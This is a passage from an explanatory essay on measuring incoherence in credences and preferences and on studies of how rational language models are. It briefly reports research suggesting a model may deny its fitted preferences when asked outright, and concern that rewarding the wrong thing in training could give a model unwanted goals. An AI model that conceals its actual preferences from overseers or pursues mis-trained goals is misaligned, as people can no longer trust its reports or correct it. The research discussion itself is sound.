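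The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Cherniak among those who change the standard of rationality to suit limited agents. It contrasts this approach with the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who kept the usual standard and studied how people fail to meet it. Someone who keeps the usual standard can also ask how far short of it a person falls.

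### Why it helps to be less incoherent

The usual standard of coherence for degrees of belief, or credences, is the probability calculus. Credences range from 0 to 1. Someone whose credences in A and not-A don't add up to 1 is incoherent, and a bettor can exploit them.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She therefore regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20. Exactly one wins, so she gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, she would lose the same amount by selling both bets for 80 cents and paying out $1.

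A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It does for beliefs what a money pump does for preferences. Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that Bruno de Finetti built on work by Frank Ramsey to show that anyone with incoherent credences must regard some Dutch book as fair.

An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows how this could happen to real people. According to Pothos and Pleskac, participants read a description of a woman named Linda, who sounded like a feminist and not like a bank teller. They ranked "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This ranking is incoherent, but we can't tell from it how incoherent the participants were. If someone's credences in the two statements were 0.15 and 0.05, she would pay 15 cents for a bet that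 pays a dollar if the first is true, and sell a similar bet on the second for 5 cents. She would then lose at least 10 cents, whatever is true of Linda. If her credences were 0.06 and 0.05, her guaranteed loss would be only one cent.

Nobody is perfectly coherent, because coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. *Settling the Unsettled* points out that most people would understandably give an unproved mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5. It seems harsh to call them irrational. Field (2021), reviewing *Unsettled Thoughts*, notes that we might therefore wonder whether ideal rationality is worth bothering with.

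Philosophers such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had used similar considerations to argue that the ideal was either irrelevant or implausible. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an ideal can matter even if nobody can attain it, as long as we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. This leaves open why it matters whether one agent is less incoherent than another, if every real agent is incoherent. Being close to an ideal isn't always worth much, just as a bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river is no more useful for crossing it than one that reaches halfway.

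Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, answers that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Both advantages are visible in the rain example. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and then add up the squared differences between these values and the person's credences. If it rains, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an inaccuracy of

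(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

and the result is the same if it stays dry. As she moves her credences towards 0.5 and 0.5, her inaccuracy falls along with her guaranteed loss.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Inaccuracy, rain or shine | Guaranteed loss on dollar bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 20 cents |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 10 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | None |

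So she benefits even if she gets only halfway to coherence. Her gain in accuracy also doesn't depend on anyone offering her bets.

The word "generally" matters in Staffel's answer because becoming coherent can make someone less accurate. If the woman changed her credences to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, she would be perfectly coherent, but if it stayed dry her inaccuracy would be 1.62, far worse than before. She is certain to benefit only if she moves towards coherence in a suitable direction. Incoherence can be harmful in principle, but Pothos and Pleskac note a lack of empirical evidence that the kinds people actually show are harmful.

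### Turning a guaranteed loss into a score

The size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of incoherence because it depends on the size of the bets. If the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 made hundred-dollar bets, she would lose $20 instead of 20 cents but be no more incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, solved this problem by dividing the loss by the amount that one party must put up, or escrow, to cover the bets.

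They called the incoherent person the bookie and the person who exploits her the gambler. For each dollar bet, the woman puts up 60 cents and the gambler puts up the other 40. Over the two bets, she puts up $1.20 and he puts up 80 cents. Her rate of incoherence is therefore

from the bookie's point of view: 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.167

from the gambler's point of view: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, added a neutral viewpoint, which uses the whole dollar at stake in each bet. Dividing the loss by the total stakes gives one neutral rate, 0.20 / 2 = 0.10, and dividing it by the largest single stake gives another, 0.20 / 1 = 0.20. In each case, the score is the highest rate that any choice of bets could produce, so it depends only on her credences.

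These rates can also be applied to decision procedures. Scientists often test all their hypotheses at the same significance level, regardless of how the data are distributed, and this practice is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) uses such a rate to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones, which the label "incoherent" alone can't do.

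### When the measures disagree

Another approach is to measure how far someone's credences are from the nearest coherent ones, without considering bets. There is more than one way to measure this distance. One is to add up the sizes of the differences between the two sets of credences, which is like measuring how far a taxi drives along a grid of streets. Another is to take the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is like measuring how far a bird flies straight across the grid.

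Suppose a man is guessing the suit of a hidden card, and his credence in each of the four suits is 0.31. The card has exactly one suit, so his credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.24. We can compare him with the woman whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.6. The nearest coherent credences are 0.25 for each suit in his case and 0.5 for each outcome in hers, whichever distance we use, although other coherent credences may tie with these on the summed distance.

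By summed distance, she is closer to coherence:

her: 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20

him: 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.24

By straight-line distance, he is:

her: √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.141

him: √(0.06² + 0.06² + 0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.12

He has more errors, but hers are larger. When the errors are squared, one of 0.10 counts nearly three times as much as one of 0.06. The betting rates don't determine which of them is more incoherent either.

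| Measure | Her: 0.6 in each of two cases | Him: 0.31 in each of four cases | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed distance | 0.20 | 0.24 | Him |
| Straight-line distance | 0.141 | 0.12 | Her |
| Loss divided by the bookie's escrow | 0.167 | 0.194 | Him |
| Loss divided by the gambler's escrow | 0.25 | 0.087 | Her |
| Loss divided by total stakes | 0.10 | 0.06 | Her |
| Loss divided by the largest stake | 0.20 | 0.24 | Him |

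Some measures suit some purposes better than others. Suppose the woman also has credences of 0.55 that her train will be late and 0.55 that it won't. Dividing by total stakes still gives her a score of 0.10, because the gambler does best to bet only on the weather. If he added equal bets on the train, his rate would fall to 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. She could therefore make her beliefs about the train perfectly coherent without improving her score. If we divide by the largest stake instead, the same change improves her score from 0.30 to 0.20. But this measure, like summed distance, tends to penalise people for having more opinions. Someone with small errors in a thousand beliefs may get a worse score than someone with a large error in his only two.

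Zynda instead ordered people by which parts of their credences are coherent. Someone whose credences were all very slightly wrong would rank badly, because hardly any part would be coherent. Zynda recognised this and regarded numerical closeness as a separate sense of "more coherent" that was also worth developing.

Even so, some comparisons are clear. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 about the rain are less incoherent than 0.6 and 0.6 by all six measures in the table. One could treat "more incoherent" as supervaluationists treat vague words, and call a comparison true only if it holds on every acceptable measure. It would then be true that the woman was less incoherent after moderating her credences, but neither true nor false that she was more incoherent than the man with the card.

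### Consistency in what someone buys

Choices need a different measure, because an observer may see what someone buys without knowing her credences. In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index that runs from 0 to 1. A shopper scores 1 if her purchases are consistent with maximising a single utility function that always gives a higher value to more goods.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and oranges. One week apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and she buys four apples and two oranges. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and four oranges. She spends $10 each time:

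first week: 4 × $2 + 2 × $1 = $10

second week: 2 × $1 + 4 × $2 = $10

In the first week, she could have bought the second week's basket for 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8. She spent more on the first basket, so she seems to prefer it. But in the second week she could have bought the first basket for 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8, and she spent $10 on the second. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

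To find out how serious this is, Afriat's method discounts small differences in cost. Let e be a number between 0 and 1. We now conclude that she prefers what she bought to an alternative only if the alternative cost less than e times what she spent. If e is 0.9, both alternatives still count, since $8 is less than $9, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, neither does, since $8 isn't less than $8. The index is the highest value of e that removes the contradiction, which is

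$8 / $10 = 0.8

Whichever basket she really likes better, she spent $10 in one week when $8 would have bought her something she liked at least as much. She wasted at least a fifth of her money that week. If the alternatives had cost $9.90 each, her index would have been 0.99, and her inconsistency would have been almost negligible.

The index assumes that utility depends only on quantities of fruit and that more is better, so an observer can't excuse every purchase by inventing a goal to fit it. But this restriction may be unfair to the shopper. If she had a guest in the second week who liked oranges, her choices were sensible, and the index is low only because it assumes her tastes stayed the same.

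As with the betting rate based on total stakes, the worst inconsistency can determine the whole score. A shopper with one serious inconsistency in a hundred purchases may score the same as another with dozens. A shopper can also get a perfect score because the test is easy. If prices never change and only her budget does, she can pick fruit at random and still score 1, as long as she spends the whole budget. A basket bought with a larger budget always costs more than one bought with a smaller budget, so her choices can never contradict one another.

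## How rational are current AI systems, by the measures in use?

Language models choose fairly consistently when the options are simple and the question keeps the same form, but much less consistently when its wording or layout changes. Their mistakes also tend to differ from people's. Each score applies only to the model tested, so the date of the test matters.

### Choosing between investments

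Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models available in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and the older GPT-4o. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies), and had to answer with a single letter. They included only "non-thinking" models, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

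When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model was more likely to choose it. The models also did well on transitivity. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. This score counts only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5.

Two other tests went worse. In one, options A and B were the same investment, so each letter should have had the same probability. The score was

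1 − (difference between the two probabilities) / (sum of the two probabilities)

A model that chose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would score 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, meaning it put almost all its probability on one letter.

In the other test, the researchers added a third investment, C, that was worse than both A and B. The odds of choosing A over B should have stayed the same. If they changed by a factor of f, the score was 2 / (1 + f). A model that favoured A over B by three to one, but became indifferent between them once C was added, would score 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15.

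| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Llama 3.1 (8B), a small and fairly old model, got the best scores in the last two columns, but even a model that tossed a coin every time would get a perfect score in both. Llama's probabilities responded only weakly to the merits of the investments, about forty times less than Gemma 4's by one estimate, which probably explains part of its success.

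A model can also score as perfectly transitive even though its individual answers contradict one another, because Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the letters swapped, and removed the effect of position before scoring. Suppose a model's preference for investment X is worth 1 on a log-odds scale, and its bias towards whichever option comes first is worth 3. The first option then gets 1 + 3 = 4 when X comes first and −1 + 3 = 2 when X comes second. Half the difference is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which correctly recovers the preference for X, yet the model would usually pick the first option both times.

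The paper reports that position made a difference only when the options were identical or nearly so, and concludes that the bias has no economic consequence because the model ends up with the same investment anyway. That is true for the investor, but the bias would matter a good deal to two suppliers offering identical goods at the same price if the model always bought from the one listed first.

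All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. The researchers estimated how much each model cared about risk by assuming that it valued an investment at

return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

where a larger β means more aversion. Take a safe investment with a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, values them at about 3.6 and 7.8 and so prefers the risky one. Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, values them at about 2.7 and −3.6 and prefers the safe one. Both are coherent, so these scores can't tell an investor which model to use.

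Other tests found larger differences in transitivity. When models judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models compare violations of seven moral principles, with two situations in each question. For the most severe violations, with the situations in their original order, GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, while Llama 4's contained a cycle. For the next most severe group, swapping the situations changed which principles formed Llama 4's cycle. A cycle that depends on the order of the situations is poor evidence that a model has a settled but incoherent moral view.

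### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget decisions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two commodities with different prices. There were four kinds of choice: between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between money for itself and for a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. For each kind, they ran a set of 25 decisions 100 times and scored every set by Afriat's index, on which 1 means perfect consistency. They also ran a parallel experiment with 347 people from across the United States.

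| Kind of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was hard enough to be informative, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated consistency. But the model's advantage disappeared when the test stated prices in the form "1 tomato costs half a point" instead of "1 point buys 2 tomatoes", a change that should have made no difference. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

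Chen and colleagues suggested that the model relies on phrases that are common in its training text. Texts about dividing things often use the phrase "50-50 split", so the model may choose the midpoint when a question looks unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone who always spends half her budget on each commodity maximises the product of the two quantities and so gets a perfect score. The model must have done something less regular in the reworded version. The example also shows that a mindless rule can pass the test. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) adds that a test with only two goods and a few budgets may miss failures that a richer one would catch.

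*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on twelve puzzles that people often get wrong, most of them from the work of Kahneman and Tversky. The researchers gave each model each puzzle ten times and checked whether each answer was correct and whether a wrong answer showed the typical human bias.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
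|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

Most of the errors differed from those people usually make. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant has chosen one of three doors and must decide whether to switch after the host opens another. People usually think that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain. The smallest Llama 2 model also concluded that it didn't matter, but only after stating that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching. Bard, asked which letters to turn over to check a rule about postage, explained why letters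 3 and 4 both needed checking and then answered "letter 4". Its answer left out part of its own conclusion, which is closer to irrationality in the strict sense than an ordinary wrong answer is.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Easier versions of the puzzles, which help people, helped the models on only one of three tasks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi thought the classic versions might have been in the training data, although the models seldom identified any puzzle by name except Monty Hall.

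More recent models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-3 made the conjunction error, the mistake people make about Linda the bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Imannezhad et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 made this kind of error in 18.8% of judgments, against 58.5% for people. Results on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, are mixed. Some researchers found less of it in reasoning models, while Lou and Sun (2026) found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when told to ignore the number.

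*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found anchoring in all seven models it tested. But when the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses, the models' choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's. The models also leaned away from loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, but results varied so much across the five questions on it that the average is uncertain. A model can therefore lack a human bias because it has the opposite one.

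### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have anything like a system of values. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and treated the combined answers as a probability. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to make this formula fit the answers as well as possible:

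probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average value they gave to the possible Democratic winners.

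When Mazeika and colleagues let the models answer freely, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Smaller models did so much less often, but even for the largest, the utilities leave many choices unexplained. Either the models often chose against their own preferences, or the forced choices didn't fully capture those preferences.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the second possibility. *Utility Engineering* had claimed that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries and rate how strongly it preferred one option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral answer, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when one was available.

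This doesn't settle which answer reveals the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright, and a neutral answer may be another such polite denial. The two teams also calculated the preferences differently. However, a forced choice can make a tiny inclination look like a firm ranking, just as someone who likes two restaurants equally might always name the one that comes first alphabetically.

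Khan and colleagues found similar effects when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's average response by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, the models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings of the same letters on three of the six cultural dimensions.

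The trend towards coherence has partly held up. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared twenty models and found that more capable ones had fewer preference cycles in choices involving questions from the website Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured options in one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. With tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from a weaker position bias in more capable models.

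A further objection concerns the formula. It treats a model as having one ranking, with inconsistencies caused by noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the inconsistencies have a pattern that noise can't explain. Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Each ranking is transitive, but the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle. With one ranking and equal noise everywhere, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The paper found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested. Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, and unequal noise can break the rule without a second ranking, but it can't produce the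 full cycle in the example.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of inconsistency. They gave models the same task many times and asked how much of the error was the same each time. The calculation uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

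Suppose that three models each calculate the number of working days between two dates four times, and the correct answer is 10.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Weak | 11, 13, 13, 15 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 / 11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Better | 9, 13, 9, 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |

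The better model has less than half the weak model's error but far higher error-incoherence. The stubborn model is always wrong, yet its error-incoherence is zero. So this measure has little to do with coherence in the philosophers' sense, and it doesn't measure overall quality either.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about how an AI should behave. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For the programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Repeated attempts that failed the same tests showed bias, while attempts that failed different tests each time showed variance.

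Error-incoherence, the share of errors that were inconsistent, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks also tend to be harder, the researchers compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the answers with more reasoning were considerably more inconsistent. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

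Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. All the models compared had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the comparison provides little evidence about the largest systems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

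From these results, the researchers predict that advanced AI systems will more often fail like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The measurements only partly support this prediction. Bias on a science question usually reflects ignorance, so a low share of bias doesn't show that a model lacks unwanted goals. The tasks also had clear correct answers that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

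### Network, character or system?

The economic theory behind several of these tests assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that tests of language models replace the budget with a prompt and the purchase with generated text. It is then unclear whether the agent being scored is the trained network, the character the network plays, or the whole system built around it.

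The network itself gives a number to every possible next word or piece of a word. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the final choice favours the highest number:

odds of A over B = e^((number for A − number for B) / temperature)

If the difference is 1, the model chooses A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25. The network is the same, but counting contradictory answers will make it look much more consistent at the lower temperature. Buchanan and Foster could read these numbers directly for seven of their twelve models. For most of the others, they had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers.

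The character a model plays can matter as much as the underlying network. If a user asks a model to play a gambler who chases his losses, a model that predicts him accurately will make terrible bets. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", and its consistency barely changed when they specified a sex, age, education or ethnicity. But *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which playing an expert, such as an economist, made models substantially less consistent. In the cover-letter experiment, telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its ratings on three of the six dimensions.

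A low score may also mean that the model plays its character badly. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from fifteen countries would. With one prompt, the gap between the models' answers and real people's answers was on average six times the gap between different countries' answers. With an automatically improved prompt, it was still nearly twice as large.

Training can change the preferences that a network expresses when the prompt doesn't give it a character to play. Buchanan and Foster chose two levels of risk aversion, trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards each, and found that its choices closely matched the target. A developer who wants a more cautious adviser can therefore train a model to be more risk-averse.

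A system built around a network may be more rational than the network itself. In the working-days example, a program could ask the better model four times and average the answers. If the errors are independent, the variance falls from 4 to 1 and the bias stays the same, so the error falls from 5 to 2 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini. A program could also present every choice to a model in both orders, which would cancel most of its position bias. The models of 2024 did worst on puzzles that needed arithmetic, which a program could pass to a calculator.

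These repairs work best when a system is answering questions. A system that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with alternatives, so inconsistency is more dangerous in agents. Someone deciding whether to use an AI system needs a score for the complete system, with the prompt, temperature and tools it will have in use. Testing the network alone is more useful for finding out why the system fails.

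### Is the rationality only imitated?

A language model learns from text, much of it written by people who were reasoning well. One view is therefore that it only imitates rationality, and that the imitation fails when a question differs from the examples it learned from. Two findings fit this view. In the 2023 budget experiment, GPT-3.5 became inconsistent when the prices appeared in a less familiar form. Models also often did better on famous puzzles than on versions that people find easier.

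But if models simply copied people, they should also have copied people's mistakes. Most of the errors in 2024 were not human-like, and GPT-5 commits the conjunction error much less often than people do. A defender of the view can reply that the training text also includes psychology books, which explain the mistakes and give the right answers. A model that imitates these books might overcorrect, which would explain why some biases are the reverse of human ones.

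The later results are harder to explain as copying. Buchanan and Foster drew their options from 170 combinations of return and risk, which allow more than 14,000 pairs, most of which have probably never appeared as questions in any text. The models still ranked the investments almost without cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple calculation on a network's internal activity could predict its utilities. In larger models, the utilities predicted this way matched the choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to them. This suggests that the network represents something like value and doesn't just store a separate answer for each pair. It doesn't prove that the network uses this representation to choose, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its decisions.

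Imitation and brittleness are also separate criticisms. A child learns long division by copying a teacher, and after enough practice can divide numbers the teacher never used. Wording can affect people's choices too, and the 347 participants in the budget experiment became less consistent when their choices took a different form. GPT-3.5 was more brittle than they were. Researchers could repeat the comparison with current models and new wordings without first settling whether the models or the people merely imitate.

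## What share of possible minds is rational?

Almost no possible minds are rational if rationality means perfection and every possibility counts equally. The share grows if minds that come close to perfection count too, and it can range from almost none to all, depending on how one describes the possibilities. This share is not the probability that a mind someone builds will be rational.

The space of possible minds contains every mind that could exist, and human minds occupy a tiny part of it. Even if we count only minds whose design fits in a trillion bits, there are two to the trillionth power designs, so a claim that all minds have some feature has that many chances to be false. This suggests that very strange minds are possible, but we can't infer from it how common they are. *Most Minds are Irrational* addresses how common irrational minds are, beginning with the preferences of economic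 agents.

### Counting preferences

Manheim imagines a shopper who prefers a candy bar to two dollars but would sell a candy bar for one dollar. If he also prefers two dollars to one, his preferences form a cycle that someone could exploit with a money pump.

To find out how common such cycles are, we can count all the preferences an agent could have among k items.

1. The items form k(k − 1)/2 pairs.
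2. If the agent prefers one item in every pair, with no ties, there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences.
3. A set contains no cycle only if it matches a ranking of the items from best to worst, and there are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 rankings.

The share without a cycle is therefore k! / 2^(k(k−1)/2).

| Items | Sets of preferences | Sets without a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
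| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | About 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | About 1 in 10 million |

Manheim concedes that real agents don't choose their preferences at random. If an apple and a million dollars were two of the items, half the sets counted here would include favouring the apple, and he wouldn't believe anyone who claimed to have that preference. The test for rationality is also lenient, because it only requires that preferences have no cycles. An agent that ranks everything backwards, preferring one dollar to two and two to a million, would pass this test.

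### Counting by degree

In the table, an agent with one cycle among ten items fails just as an agent with dozens does. To distinguish them, we can count the triples of items that form a cycle. Counting triples is enough to detect longer cycles too, because any longer cycle implies a cyclic triple. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one.

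Three items allow eight sets of preferences, two of which are cyclic, so on average a quarter of the triples in a random set are cyclic. Ten items contain 120 triples, which gives an average of 30 cyclic ones. The statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith worked out the largest possible number in 1940. As Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, restate it, the maximum for an even number of items is (k³ − 4k)/24, which is 40 for ten items. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is

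1 − (number of cyclic triples / largest possible number)

so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1, and random preferences among ten items score 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 on average. The formulas in Harris and McShane also make it possible to calculate how many sets come close to perfection.

| Lowest score allowed | Cyclic triples allowed, out of 120 | Share of all sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | About 1 in 10 million |
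| 0.9 | 4 | About 1 in 122,000 |
| 0.75 | 10 | About 1 in 2,200 |

Accepting a score of 0.9 makes the share about eighty times larger, but still tiny. Most random sets have between 25 and 35 cyclic triples, so they are far from consistent, though not as inconsistent as possible.

A random agent's average score depends on the number of items, so the average of 0.25 doesn't mean that random agents in general are a quarter of the way to rationality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of items grows, the largest possible share of cyclic triples falls towards one quarter, which is the average share under random choice. With a hundred items, the maximum is 41,650 cyclic triples and a random set of preferences has 40,425 on average, for a score of about 0.03. When there are many items, nearly all possible sets of preferences are therefore close to the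 worst possible.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, noted that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triples only by its simplicity and convenience. Another way to measure the degree of inconsistency is to find the ranking that agrees with as many of the agent's preferences as possible and count how many disagree with it. Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, proved that with ten items at least 25 of the 45 preferences always fit some ranking. They put an item that the agent prefers to at least half of the others at the top, then repeat this with the remaining items. The steps satisfy at least 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 preferences, which add up to 25.

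No agent can therefore be wholly inconsistent by this measure. The worst possible result is that the best-fitting ranking agrees with only about half of the agent's preferences. The argument in Erdős and Moon also implies that, for almost every set of preferences over very many items, even the best-fitting ranking agrees with barely more than half of them.

The two measures can rank two agents' consistency in opposite orders. Suppose one agent ranks ten items perfectly except that it prefers the last item to the first. Only that preference is out of place, but it forms a cycle with each of the eight items in between, so the agent scores 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. Another agent has three separate cycles of three items each and is otherwise consistent. It has three preferences out of place but only three cyclic triples, so it scores 0.925.

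Both measures also assume that an agent's preferences stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who shuffles the candidates and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled list. The judge's answers contain no cycles and score 1, but the judge would produce a different ranking the next time. They recommend also measuring how closely repeated rankings agree. They had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable.

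### The chess estimate

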